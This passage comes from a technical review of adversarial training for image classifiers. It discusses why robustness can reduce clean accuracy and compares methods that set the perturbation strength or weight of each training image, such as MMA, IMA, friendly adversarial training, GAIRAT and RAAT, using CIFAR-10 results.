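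The usual budget easily allows a perturbation as long as R*, since changing 340 of an image's 1,024 pixels by 8/255 is enough. To carry the image across the true border, the perturbation must also point towards the blend, and the blend must differ from the image by no more than 8/255 at every pixel value. Only 132 of 450,000 combinations of an image and another class had a blend closer than 1.375. R* is therefore better read as the distance at which wrong labels become possible than as evidence that ordinary adversarial training produces many of them.

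Kienitz and colleagues also tested the harm directly. Adding the 132 blends to the training set had no measurable effect. They then compared each blend's distance with half the distance from its original image to that image's nearest neighbour of another class, and found 26,608 blends that were too close. Adding these with the original image's label lowered accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, while adding them with the neighbours' label raised it. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, both versions lowered accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result shows that points in the same positions can help or harm depending on their label. It doesn't show how much of the usual loss of accuracy comes from wrong labels, because these points are blends and not adversarial examples.

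### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, accepts that accurate and robust classifiers exist but suggests that the models in use may be too simple to represent one. In one example, an input is a list of 100,000 numbers, each equal to the label (+1 or −1) with probability 51% and to its opposite with probability 49%. A linear classifier that adds them up almost never errs, because the sum is about 2,000 in the direction of the label, with a random spread of about 300. But an attacker who can change each number by 0.5 can shift the sum by 50,000. Every other linear classifier also has substantial robust error. A slightly more complex classifier undoes the attacker's changes by rounding each number to +1 or −1 before adding.

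Nakkiran proved that, for linear classifiers that add up some subset of the numbers, the robust error approaches 100% as the clean error approaches zero. This trade-off comes from the restriction to simple classifiers, since it disappears when the rounding step is added.

Robustness can add far more complexity than rounding does. In Nakkiran's other example, the first number in the input reveals the label, but the attacker can change that number enough to erase the information. The remaining numbers also determine the label, but through a function so irregular that computing it takes exponential time. An ordinary classifier is always right on clean inputs using only the first number, but a robust one has to compute the function.

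Modern image networks seem flexible enough to represent a boundary that is both robust and accurate. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019), an adversarially trained network classified 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly even under attack, but only 87.3% of the clean test images. It could fit a robust boundary to its training set, so the loss in accuracy came from generalizing poorly to new images. This evidence is strong but not conclusive, because a network may be able to fit a robust boundary to 50,000 particular images without being able to represent one that is also correct for new images.

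Robust boundaries seem to be more complex. Kienitz and colleagues took 13 published robust models and retrained the same architectures in the ordinary way. In the four pairs reported in detail, the robust models gave the nearest blends the same class as the original image in 79% to 94% of cases, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary models. The robust boundaries therefore had to bend around more of these points. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) finds that more complex image classifiers are more robust to most of the gradient-based attacks tested, although simpler ones can do better against an attack that uses only the network's scores. These results don't show that current networks are unable to represent the boundary they need.

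### A model flexible enough to draw any boundary

With a sufficiently flexible model, robustness need not move the boundary far. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved this in October 2026 for problems with two classes. They compare the ideal boundary, which gives the fewest errors on clean inputs, with the boundary that gives the lowest robust error at budget ε. With unlimited data, the largest distance $D$ between the regions that the two boundaries enclose, within any bounded part of the input space, satisfies

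$$D \leq \begin{cases} C_0 \sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the ideal boundary may have corners} \\ C_1\, \varepsilon & \text{if the ideal boundary is smooth} \end{cases}$$

The result holds for any way of measuring perturbation size, though what counts as smooth depends on that choice. Examples in the same work indicate that neither rate can be improved.

If a flat stretch of boundary shifts slightly towards class 0, correctly classified class 1 points that were just under ε from it become safe, and correctly classified class 0 points that were just over ε from it become vulnerable. At the robust optimum, this gain and loss balance. The ideal boundary runs where the two classes are equally dense at the boundary itself. If the densities change gradually, they differ little over a distance of ε, so the robust optimum is close to the ideal boundary. Curvature adds a correction, which fits the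 weaker bound for boundaries with corners. Inputs near the ideal boundary are also almost equally likely to belong to either class, so a small shift there adds few clean errors.

The new bound doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues, although Morris and colleagues describe the earlier example as being only about linear classifiers. The bound is informative when the attacker's budget is small compared with the distance over which the class densities change, whereas the attacker in that example has at least twice the budget needed to cancel the weak features.

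In the smooth case, $C_1$ typically grows in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which is 3,072 for CIFAR images. Multiplying that by a budget of 8/255 gives about 96, on a scale where pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so the bound is uninformative at that budget unless the remaining factors are tiny. It is still a large improvement on an earlier bound by Morris and Murray, which was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. For a CIFAR image at the same budget, that expression is 0.999, almost the same as at a budget of 1.

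Morris and colleagues also prove a version for finite training sets, and its demand for data is out of reach. The training points have to fill the input space so densely that the typical gap between them,

$$\left(\frac{\log n}{n}\right)^{1/d}$$

for $n$ points in more than two dimensions, falls below a constant times $\varepsilon^{3/2}$ when the boundary may have corners, or slightly below the order of $\varepsilon^2$ when it is smooth. Because of the $d$-th root, $n$ has to grow roughly like $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ or $\varepsilon^{-2d}$. For CIFAR images and a budget of 8/255, the smaller of these is about $10^{6900}$, leaving constants aside. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

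The theorem assumes that both classes occur with positive density throughout the domain. It therefore doesn't cover the separated classes that Yang and colleagues describe, or the possibility that images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would reduce the exponent. So the theorem makes it less plausible that small budgets force a large loss of accuracy, but it doesn't guarantee what a network can learn from a real image set.

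### Data that are too few

A training set can be too small even when the model class contains an accurate and robust model and every added point has the right label. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in 2020 with linear regression, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The prediction is $x \cdot \theta$, and the true parameters $\theta^*$ generate the targets without noise.

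Suppose that $x$ has three components and the only training point is (0, 0, 1). It determines the third parameter and leaves the first two open. Let their true values be 1 and 0.2. Many parameter vectors fit the data, and the rule is to choose the shortest one, which sets the open parameters to zero. (The rule stands in for the fact that large networks can fit their training data in many ways and training somehow picks one.) The standard error is the average squared error on clean inputs. If inputs vary independently, with variance 1 in the first direction and 10 in the second, it is

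$$1 \times (1 - 0)^2 + 10 \times (0.2 - 0)^2 = 1.40$$

Now add the point (1, 1, 0) with its correct target, 1.2. The first two parameters must now sum to 1.2, and the shortest solution is (0.6, 0.6). The standard error becomes

$$1 \times (1 - 0.6)^2 + 10 \times (0.2 - 0.6)^2 = 1.76$$

The added point improved the first parameter, whose error fell from 1 to 0.4. It also pushed the second from 0.2 too low to 0.4 too high, and errors in that direction cost ten times as much. Had the variance in the second direction been less than seven times that in the first, the same point would have lowered the total error. Other added points give quite different results:

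| Points added | Estimate of the first two parameters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1.40 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.76 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.2) | 1.00 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.40 |
| (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0.2) | 0 |

Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues gives the change for any data and any added points. Write $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the inputs, which records how much they vary in each direction. Take the part of $\theta^*$ that the original data leave open and divide it into $v$, which the added points determine, and $w$, which stays open even with them. Then

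$$E_{\text{before}} - E_{\text{after}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\, w^\top \Sigma v$$

where $E_{\text{before}}$ is the standard error of the estimate from the original data alone and $E_{\text{after}}$ is the standard error once the new points are included. The first term on the right is the benefit of what the new points reveal, and it is never negative. The second can be negative, when fitting the new points disturbs directions that are still open. In the example, $v = (0.6, 0.6)$ and $w = (0.4, -0.4)$. The benefit is 3.96 and the second term is −4.32, so the standard error rises by 0.36.

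Raghunathan and colleagues derive three conditions, each of which is enough to make the addition safe:

- The inputs vary equally in all directions, so that $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix.
- The original and added points together span the whole space, which leaves nothing open.
- There is a single added point, and it lies along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. In the example, that means along one of the axes.

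They also show that a large increase in clean error requires the true parameter vector to be considerably longer than the original estimate. Adding correctly labeled points lowers clean accuracy most when the true function is complex and a simple model already did well on most inputs.

Their 2019 paper gives a similar example that is closer to adversarial training. The true function is a staircase, with a flat step around each whole number, and nearly all inputs are whole numbers. A sloping straight line fits these inputs well, but robust training also has to fit the flat stretch around each training point, so it produces a staircase. With 40 training points, the sample is too small to place all the steps, and the robust model generalizes poorly. With 25,000, the sample includes every common input, and the robust model becomes more accurate than the ordinary one. Randomly placed perturbations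 cause a similar drop in accuracy on small samples, so the perturbations don't have to be worst-case to do harm. When the true function is a level line, which makes the robust solution simple too, adversarial training helps at every sample size.

The evidence from images is mixed. Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 and found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the subset grew. They extrapolate that enough data would close it. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, most clearly on MNIST, but fell behind ordinary training when there were more. On MNIST, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was more accurate, and they attribute the difference to a better starting point for training.

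A 2020 theoretical result by Min and colleagues could explain part of the disagreement. As Raghunathan and colleagues report it, the gap first widens and then narrows with more data when the adversary is weak, and it never closes when the adversary is strong enough to change the true answer. Experiments with different perturbation budgets and sample sizes could therefore have measured different parts of the same curve, but nobody has shown that this happened on CIFAR-10.

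The effect of much larger training sets seems more persuasive. When Xu and colleagues added generated images, DyART's clean accuracy rose close to the 95% or 96% that ordinary training gives on networks of similar size, and its robust accuracy rose too. We would not expect both to improve like this if the two goals inherently conflicted. Raghunathan and colleagues recommend a related remedy, robust self-training, which uses unlabelled images.

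### A definition that asks for constant predictions

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute part of the drop in clean accuracy to the loss that adversarial training minimizes. Suppose an unclear image has true label probabilities of 70% cat and 30% dog, and a small permitted change makes them 80% and 20%. The usual robust loss compares the model's prediction for the changed image with the probabilities for the original. It therefore penalizes a model that correctly predicts 80% cat for the changed image, so predicting the true probabilities does not minimize the loss.

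Write $p$ for the true probabilities and $q$ for the model's. The usual robust error is the average over inputs of

$$\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, q(y|x')\big)$$

where the maximum runs over all $x'$ within the budget. The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are equal. Pang and colleagues replace $p(y|x)$ with $p(y|x')$, so that the prediction at each point has to match the truth at that point. They call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. Its optimum is $q = p$, the same as for ordinary training. On a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 training points, a small network that minimized the usual error settled on a curve that was too smooth, while one that minimized SCORE came close to the true probabilities.

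For real images nobody knows $p$, and the attack would also need to know how $p$ changes from one image to the next. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing the KL divergence with a true distance, one that obeys the triangle inequality. For any such distance,

$$|R_{\text{usual}} - C| \;\leq\; R_{\text{SCORE}} \;\leq\; R_{\text{usual}} + C$$

Here $C$ is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. The upper bound on SCORE falls as the usual error falls. But the lower bound means that once the usual error is below $C$, reducing it further forces SCORE up again. In a one-dimensional test with $C$ at about 0.12, SCORE began to rise when the usual error reached roughly that value, while the usual error kept falling. Pang and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of robust overfitting but don't call it conclusive.

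They used the squared error between the two sets of probabilities as the training loss because plain distances worked badly. The table gives their results in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method | Loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | KL divergence | 82.46 | 48.39 |
| Adversarial training | Squared error | 82.13 | 49.41 |
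| TRADES | KL divergence | 81.47 | 49.14 |
| TRADES | Squared error | 83.50 | 49.44 |

The new loss gained one point of robust accuracy in plain adversarial training and two points of clean accuracy in TRADES. Most of the drop in clean accuracy remains, since an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 reaches 93.0% in the VanillaBench comparison. These results also do not show that SCORE's definition caused the gain, because squared error limits how much a badly misclassified example can add to the loss, which could help independently of SCORE.

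Pang and colleagues agree that a trade-off persists when data are limited. They also keep the usual test of robust accuracy, because they assume that the most likely label stays the same within the budget even if its probability changes. Their criticism therefore applies to how models learn and does not change the measured robust accuracies.

### Which explanations fit together

Most of these accounts can be true at once, because they apply to different perturbation budgets and different images. If a perturbation carries an input over the true border, robustness and clean accuracy conflict, and no amount of data will reconcile them. If it stays within the border, the drop in clean accuracy comes from learning. A more complex boundary takes both a richer model and more examples to learn, so model complexity and data are closely linked. Nakkiran says that the competing hypotheses can overlap.

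These explanations are easy to reconcile, except for the claim that robustness at the usual perturbation budget unavoidably causes a large loss of clean accuracy on image benchmarks. The separation between classes and the gain from training on generated images are both evidence against that claim. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the loss is probably due mainly to a shortage of data, with some real conflict between robustness and accuracy on images that are already ambiguous.

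An adversarial example added to the training data should keep its original label only if it stays on its own side of the true border between classes. If it crosses that border, keeping the label creates a conflict in the data, which can be avoided by perturbing the image less or changing the label. Helper examples address the related problem of margins that grow larger than the perturbation budget requires.

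If the model is too simple, extra points only force it into a worse compromise, and a larger network helps more. The regression example shows that a correctly labelled point can still do harm, because it can fix the model's behaviour in one direction while making it worse in others. Perturbed copies of the same 50,000 images provide little information about how new images differ from them, so they work best together with new images that cover the directions in which natural inputs vary most. SCORE favours soft labels that change with the perturbation over a copy of the original label.

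## Choosing how far to perturb each training point

Plain adversarial training gives every image the same budget, although some images can move much further than others before they reach another class. In the one-dimensional example, suppose there is a class 1 point at 0.2 and a class 0 point at −0.1. With a budget of 0.1, the attacked copies lie at 0.1 and 0, and a boundary at 0.05 separates them. With a budget of 0.5, they lie at −0.3 and 0.4. The copies have swapped sides, and the worst-case loss is lowest for a classifier that gives both classes a probability of 50% whatever the input. The copies stay on their original sides only if the budget is below 0.15, half the distance between the two points. For a class 1 point at 3, a budget that small has almost no effect, because the classifier already gives the perturbed copy a probability of nearly 100% for class 1.

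*Increasing-Margin Adversarial (IMA) Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar result for networks trained to detect COVID-19 in lung scans, with perturbations measured in straight-line distance. Training with a budget of 10 gave 92.3% accuracy against attacks of size 1. A budget of 20 gave only 25.5% against the same attacks, although clean accuracy was slightly higher. The paper's explanation is that a budget of 10 was just below most images' margins, while larger perturbations crossed the true border between the classes.

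Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) object in *MMA Training* that the perturbation budget is largely arbitrary, because the usual settings allow some changes that people can see. Images also differ in how ambiguous they are, so even a well-chosen average budget is wrong for many of them.

### Perturbing to the nearest boundary

Max-margin adversarial training, or MMA, is the method that Ding and colleagues proposed instead. It perturbs each correctly classified image just far enough to reach the decision boundary. The goal is to minimize

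$$\sum_{i \in S^+} \max\{0,\; d_{\max} - R(x_i)\} \;+\; \beta \sum_{j \in S^-} L(x_j, y_j)$$

where $S^+$ contains the images that the network currently classifies correctly and $S^-$ the rest. The first sum rewards larger margins $R(x_i)$ until they reach a ceiling $d_{\max}$. The second is the ordinary loss on misclassified images, which MMA leaves unperturbed because they have no margin to enlarge.

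Training can treat the nearest boundary point as fixed during each step, as in DyART. Ding and colleagues proved that a small enough step that lowers the loss at that point also increases the margin. In practice, MMA finds the boundary point, gives it the original image's label and trains on it with cross-entropy.

The search starts with an ordinary PGD attack of some initial size. If the attack succeeds, MMA searches the line between the perturbed image and the original for the point where the prediction flips. If it fails, MMA searches further out along the same line, up to a maximum length. The distance found this way usually overestimates the margin, because the nearest boundary point may lie in another direction.

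Like DyART, MMA smooths the maximum over rival classes, so on the resulting boundary the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly one half. The factor $1 - p$, which controls how strongly a copy pulls on the boundary, is therefore 0.5 for every copy. Under a fixed budget, this factor can approach 1 for copies deep inside another class, so those copies pull hardest. MMA removes that imbalance, but it does not divide by the slope of the logit margin as DyART does. Images around which the scores change steeply therefore count for more than they would if training followed the exact gradient of the margins.

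Ding and colleagues also use the margin to reinterpret ordinary adversarial training. If the fixed budget is smaller than an image's margin, training raises a lower bound on that margin. If the budget is larger, training raises an upper bound, which does not necessarily change the margin.

A weakness of the MMA objective is that it does not always push the boundary toward the midpoint between two points. For any boundary between the points at 0.2 and −0.1, their margins add up to 0.3. As long as both margins are below the ceiling, the pulls of the two boundary copies cancel exactly, and the objective has the same value wherever the boundary lies between the points, even if it almost touches one of them.

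### Growing the margins gradually

Increasing-margin adversarial training, or IMA, adds the clean loss on correctly classified images, which settles the matter. In the two-point example, that loss is lowest with the boundary at 0.05, the midpoint. IMA also stores an estimated margin $E(x)$ for every training image and enlarges it a little at a time. The full algorithm needs a largest margin $\varepsilon_{\max}$, a growth step $\Delta$ (for example, $\varepsilon_{\max}$ divided by the number of epochs) and a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1. Every $E(x)$ starts at $\Delta$. Each epoch then runs as follows:

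1. Classify a batch of clean images and separate the misclassified ones from the correct ones.
2. For each correctly classified image $x$, run PGD with budget $E(x)$ and classify every intermediate point. If all of them are still correct, make no copy of $x$.
3. If the prediction flips along the way, take the last correct point and the wrong one that follows it. Halve the segment between them ten times to find a point $x_n$ on the boundary, and give it the label of $x$.
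4. Update the network with the loss $\big[(1-\beta)(L_0 + L_1) + \beta L_2\big] / \text{batch size}$. Here $L_0$ is the summed loss on the misclassified clean images, $L_1$ on the correctly classified clean images, and $L_2$ on the boundary copies.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 for the remaining batches.
6. Update every stored margin. If the search found a boundary point, replace $E(x)$ with the average of $E(x)$ and the distance $\|x - x_n\|$. If it found none, add $\Delta$ to $E(x)$. Keep the result between 0 and $\varepsilon_{\max}$.

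One can picture a ball growing around each image until it meets the ball of an image from another class. The IMA paper argues that the boundary then reaches an equilibrium. If the perturbed copies from two classes are spread in the same way along their shared boundary, their combined loss is lowest when the network gives both classes equal probability there, so shifting the boundary in either direction raises the loss. Requiring the copies to be spread this way is a strong condition, and the algorithm does not guarantee it.

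The stored margins also seem to help. If the boundary drifts away from an image, that image's ball no longer reaches the boundary, so the image stops pushing it. Images on the other side still push the boundary, so it tends to move back.

The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results in per cent. Budgets are Euclidean (L2) distances, and the attack is PGD with 100 steps. The fixed-budget networks trained on clean and perturbed images in equal parts.

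| Method | Largest training perturbation | Clean accuracy | Robust, ε = 0.5 | Robust, ε = 1.0 | Robust, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 0.5 | 89.10 | 65.61 | 33.23 | 11.29 |
| Fixed budget | 1.0 | 83.25 | 66.69 | 46.11 | 26.16 |
| Fixed budget | 1.5 | 75.80 | 62.74 | 48.35 | 33.80 |
| MMA | 1.0 | 88.02 | 66.19 | 37.80 | 15.61 |
| MMA | 3.0 | 82.11 | 64.25 | 47.61 | 33.48 |
| IMA | 1.0 | 89.35 | 65.30 | 37.08 | 17.73 |
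| IMA | 3.0 | 88.07 | 66.13 | 41.07 | 23.09 |

MMA with a ceiling of 3.0 is about as robust as training with a fixed budget of 1.5, and its clean accuracy is 6 points higher, which is good evidence for setting the budget separately for each image. IMA is the least sensitive to its setting, since tripling the largest margin lowers its clean accuracy by only 1.3 points. It also gains less robustness against large perturbations than MMA does. The paper concludes that IMA is better than MMA, but its main comparison uses MMA with a ceiling of 1.0. With a higher ceiling, the choice between them depends on how much clean accuracy one is willing to give up.

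The paper also claims that MMA overestimates margins. On the lung scans, about a sixth of MMA's margin estimates exceeded 30, yet accuracy under attacks of size 30 was zero. The estimates are for training images and the accuracy is for test images, so poor generalization could explain part of the mismatch.

These figures come from PGD, and some of the lung-scan results show that PGD missed successful attacks. One network's measured accuracy was 1.5% against attacks of size up to 3 and 23% against attacks of size up to 30. True robust accuracy can't rise with the size limit, because the larger limit allows every perturbation that the smaller one does.

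### Stopping soon after the label flips

Running ordinary PGD and stopping it early takes less computation than the boundary search that MMA and IMA need. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) call this friendly adversarial training in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*. They want to avoid what they call cross-over mixture, the situation of the two swapped copies above. In their two-dimensional illustration, the later steps of a ten-step attack move the copies far into the other class's region, where the network cannot fit both them and the clean points.

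They looked for the same effect in a small network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes. In one of its last layers, the representations of the clean images formed two separate groups. The groups overlapped heavily for full-strength adversarial examples and much less for early-stopped ones.

The friendly example for an image is the one with the *lowest* loss among those that the network misclassifies with some confidence:

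$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x' - x\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{such that} \quad L(f(x'), y) - \min_c L(f(x'), c) \geq \rho$$

The condition requires the loss for the correct label to exceed the loss for the predicted label by at least $\rho$. Zhang and colleagues approximate this by running PGD for $\tau$ more steps after the first misclassification. PGD stops at the first misclassification if $\tau = 0$, and the method becomes plain adversarial training if $\tau$ equals the total number of steps. An image that the attack never pushes across the boundary gets the full number of steps, so images with large margins are treated the same as in plain adversarial training.

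Zhang and colleagues justify the change with an upper bound on robust error. The bound adds the clean loss to a term that uses the lowest loss plus $\rho$ where the attack succeeds and the highest loss where it fails. This works because a single misclassified point within the budget counts as a robust error, however small its loss. The bound is tighter than the one for conventional methods, which use the highest loss in both cases, but a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better network.

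Early stopping also sets a schedule of attack strength automatically. At the start of training, one or two steps are enough to change the network's prediction, so the examples are mild. As the boundary moves away from the training points, the attack needs more steps and the examples become stronger. Early stopping also reduces computation, since the attack skips the steps after the prediction changes.

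In the one-dimensional example, with the boundary at 0 and the clean point at 0.2, a friendly attack with steps of 0.15 stops at −0.10. One training step on this copy moves the boundary to −0.14, compared with −0.17 for the full-strength copy at −0.3 and −0.13 for a copy on the boundary. Stopping early therefore preserves most of the boundary's movement. It has a larger effect on where the network is trained to predict the label, which shifts from −0.3 to −0.10.

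In *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, Hameed and Buesser (2022) train on both the full-strength adversarial example and the first intermediate point that the network misclassifies, which keeps the original label. Saving that point during the attack takes one extra forward pass. They call these points "helper" examples, although helper examples usually carry another class's label. The added points replace clean images, which raise clean accuracy but reduce robustness when mixed with full-strength examples.

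Hameed and Buesser tested adding boundary examples on top of two remedies for robust overfitting. Temporal ensembling penalizes predictions that stray from a running average of the network's earlier ones, and weight perturbation makes small harmful changes to the weights during training. On CIFAR-100, adding boundary examples to the two remedies combined raised clean accuracy from 56.6% to 62.5%, while robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 27.1% to 26.6%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 81.1% to 83.7% and robust accuracy fell by 0.3 points. These are averages over five runs, but they used the test data to pick the best epoch of each run.

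### More weight or less perturbation

All of these methods perturb boundary samples less than other samples. Another group of methods gives boundary samples the most importance. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), or GAIRAT, makes a full-strength adversarial example for every image and then weights the losses. It finds the fewest PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify each image, and an image that needs fewer steps never receives a smaller weight than one that needs more. According to *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021), GAIRAT scales the weights to average 1 and keeps them equal during an initial period, when the step counts are not yet very informative.

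The aim is to strengthen the network where robustness is weakest. Explicit weights are needed because the cross-entropy loss, though higher for exposed images, stops giving them enough emphasis as training proceeds. The GAIRAT paper attributes this to what it calls the blocking effect, in which a network that trains on the examples with the highest loss learns to prevent high losses.

Counting steps is a crude way to measure distance, because a ten-step attack gives only about ten distinct values and the count depends on the path the attack takes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, replaced the count with continuous measures based on the network's class probabilities. Their method, MAIL, also gives more weight to images near the boundary. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust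 Samples* applies a similar principle through a penalty term and reports gains in both clean and robust accuracy.

The argument for perturbing boundary samples less is that their full-strength copies may be mislabeled. The network can fit such a copy by bending the boundary around it, but this does little to help it classify new images. Giving the copy extra weight would make the problem worse.

The two camps disagree less than it seems, because how much weight to give a point and how far to move it are separate choices. DyART, for example, places each copy on the nearest boundary and also gives more weight to points with small margins. GAIRAT's argument is about where robustness is lacking and MMA's is about how far from the original point a label can be trusted, so both could be right. Benchmark scores don't settle the question, since GAIRAT, MAIL and MMA all score well below plain adversarial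 training under AutoAttack in the CIFAR-10 figures that Wang and colleagues collected.

### What weaker perturbation of boundary samples does

In the April 2026 paper that introduced Robust Alignment, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of perturbing boundary samples. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, including misclassified images without perturbing them. They counted a correctly classified image as a boundary sample if an attack with a tenth of that budget, 0.8/255, could change its predicted class. They then repeated the training, each time reducing the budget for one group of images to 0.8/255 or leaving that group unperturbed.

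Reducing the perturbation on boundary samples made almost no difference to the network's final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same reduction on the other images destroyed much of the robustness, so Wang and colleagues conclude that fully perturbing those images is vital for robustness.

This result favours perturbing boundary samples less. It is weaker evidence about how much each image contributes, because the two groups probably differ greatly in size. Few correctly classified images are likely to have a margin below a tenth of the budget, and changing so few images may have little effect, whichever they are. Weakening the attack on an equal number of randomly chosen images would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also varied only how far the copies were from the original images, but Wang and colleagues extend their conclusion to weights,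 which GAIRAT and MAIL change.

Their explanation concerns the network's internal representations. Ordinary adversarial training uses the same hard label for every version of an image, which encourages the network to represent all versions alike. Wang and colleagues would prefer the representation to change in step with the input, as long as the predicted class stays the same. Write $h_k(x)$ for the representation after layer $k$ and $\Delta$ for the adversarial perturbation. Their ideal, Robust Alignment, is

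$$h_k(x + \mu\Delta) - h_k(x) = \mu\,\big(h_k(x + \Delta) - h_k(x)\big) \qquad 0 \leq \mu \leq 1$$

for every layer. Half the perturbation should produce half the change.

Nobody can impose this condition on a network exactly, so their training method, RAAT, approaches it in two ways. It trains on a full-strength example if the network withstands the attack of 0.8/255, and on the weak example otherwise. It also adds an interpolation term for correctly classified images. RAAT makes two randomly cropped and flipped versions of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and an adversarial example from each, $x_1'$ and $x_2'$. It blends the adversarial examples in a random proportion $m$ and compares the network's prediction for the blend with the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked versions:

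$$\mathrm{JS}\Big(f\big(m x_1' + (1-m) x_2'\big) \,\Big\|\, m f(x_1) + (1-m) f(x_2)\Big)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. The second half of the expression acts as a soft label that changes with the blend.

Wang and colleagues expand a squared-error version of this term into derivatives of the network's output, starting with the second derivative. The term therefore penalizes curvature but not slope, which fits the aim of letting predictions change steadily without sudden bends. The derivation assumes a perturbation budget close to zero, so it is more useful for explaining the idea than for predicting behaviour at 8/255.

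With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT reached 83.7% clean accuracy and 47.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 82.9% and 46.7% for plain adversarial training. An earlier method that also requires consistent predictions for two versions of an image, but perturbs every image fully, reached 83.4% and 47.7%. Wang and colleagues tested RAAT's two components separately, and each improved both accuracies. But RAAT's small lead over the earlier method suggests that consistency contributes more to the gain than the weaker perturbation does.

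### Hard examples and memorization

If perturbing some images less does not reduce robustness, perhaps training could omit those images altogether. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, tried this with hard examples, the images that a network misclassifies most often during training. Hard examples differ from boundary samples, which the network currently classifies correctly, though the two groups are likely to overlap.

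Removing the hardest 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images before adversarial training raised robust accuracy under a strong automated attack from 51.8% to 53.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 87.2% to 84.7%. Removing the easiest 10,000 instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.7% and barely changed clean accuracy. Robustness peaked when about the hardest 20% of images were removed. Removing hard images helped less with smaller perturbation budgets.

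An attack increases the difficulty of hard examples more than that of easy ones. Lee and colleagues proved this for a linear classifier under mild conditions, measuring difficulty by the length of the loss gradient. In the one-dimensional example, an attack of size 0.5 raises the factor $1 - p$ from 0.40 to 0.65 for the point at 0.2, but only from 0.002 to 0.007 for the point at 3.

Further experiments indicate that the network memorizes the hard images without learning anything general from them:

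- A network that trained on the 5,000 hardest images could classify up to 100% of them correctly under attack. A network that trained on everything else got 0% of them right under attack.
- Adversarial training on the 10,000 hardest images alone gave 8.7% robust accuracy on the test set, worse than guessing, while the 10,000 easiest gave 39.6%. In ordinary training the two sets were almost equally useful, with clean accuracies of 77.6% and 78.5%.
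- Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels left robust accuracy about where it was. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest reduced it.

The result with random labels is the strongest evidence, because the correct labels of those images evidently contributed very little to robustness. The timing also fits with robust overfitting, since robust accuracy on the hard training images began to rise after the first cut in the learning rate, just as robust accuracy on the test set began to fall.

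Lee and colleagues built a theory around these findings. Normal examples in their model have one strong feature and many weak ones, as in the example from Tsipras and colleagues. Hard examples have a "memorization" feature instead of the strong one, and it withstands attacks on training images but not on new ones. The more hard examples the training set contains, the more weight the classifier shifts from the strong feature to the memorization feature. Lee and colleagues prove that this shift lowers robust accuracy on both normal and hard test examples, and that it lowers clean accuracy on normal examples but raises it on hard ones. Overall robust accuracy therefore always falls, while overall clean accuracy can rise or fall.

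The theorems are less persuasive than the experiments, partly because they assume that hard examples contain nothing robust to learn. The number of hard examples also affects the accuracy formulas only in combination with the classifier's constant term $b$. With $b = 0$, the natural choice for two symmetric classes, adding hard examples would not change these accuracies.

Since removal costs clean accuracy and the right cut-off is hard to find, Lee and colleagues keep the hard images and soften their labels. If $s$ is an image's difficulty, scaled from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, the target probability for its correct class is

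$$1 - (1 - \lambda)\,s$$

and the other classes share the remainder equally. The easiest image keeps its hard label, and the hardest gets a target of $\lambda$. On CIFAR-10, this raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 51.8% to 54.0% and left clean accuracy at 87.1%. Spreading the same total amount of smoothing evenly over all images gave only 52.0%, so the gain depends on which labels one softens.

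These results are consistent with those of Wang and colleagues. Hard or exposed images seem to help the network classify clean images, but full-strength copies with hard labels add little robustness or even reduce it. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also attributes the late decline in robust accuracy to fitting hard adversarial examples. It proves for linear and more general models that the harm grows with the perturbation budget.

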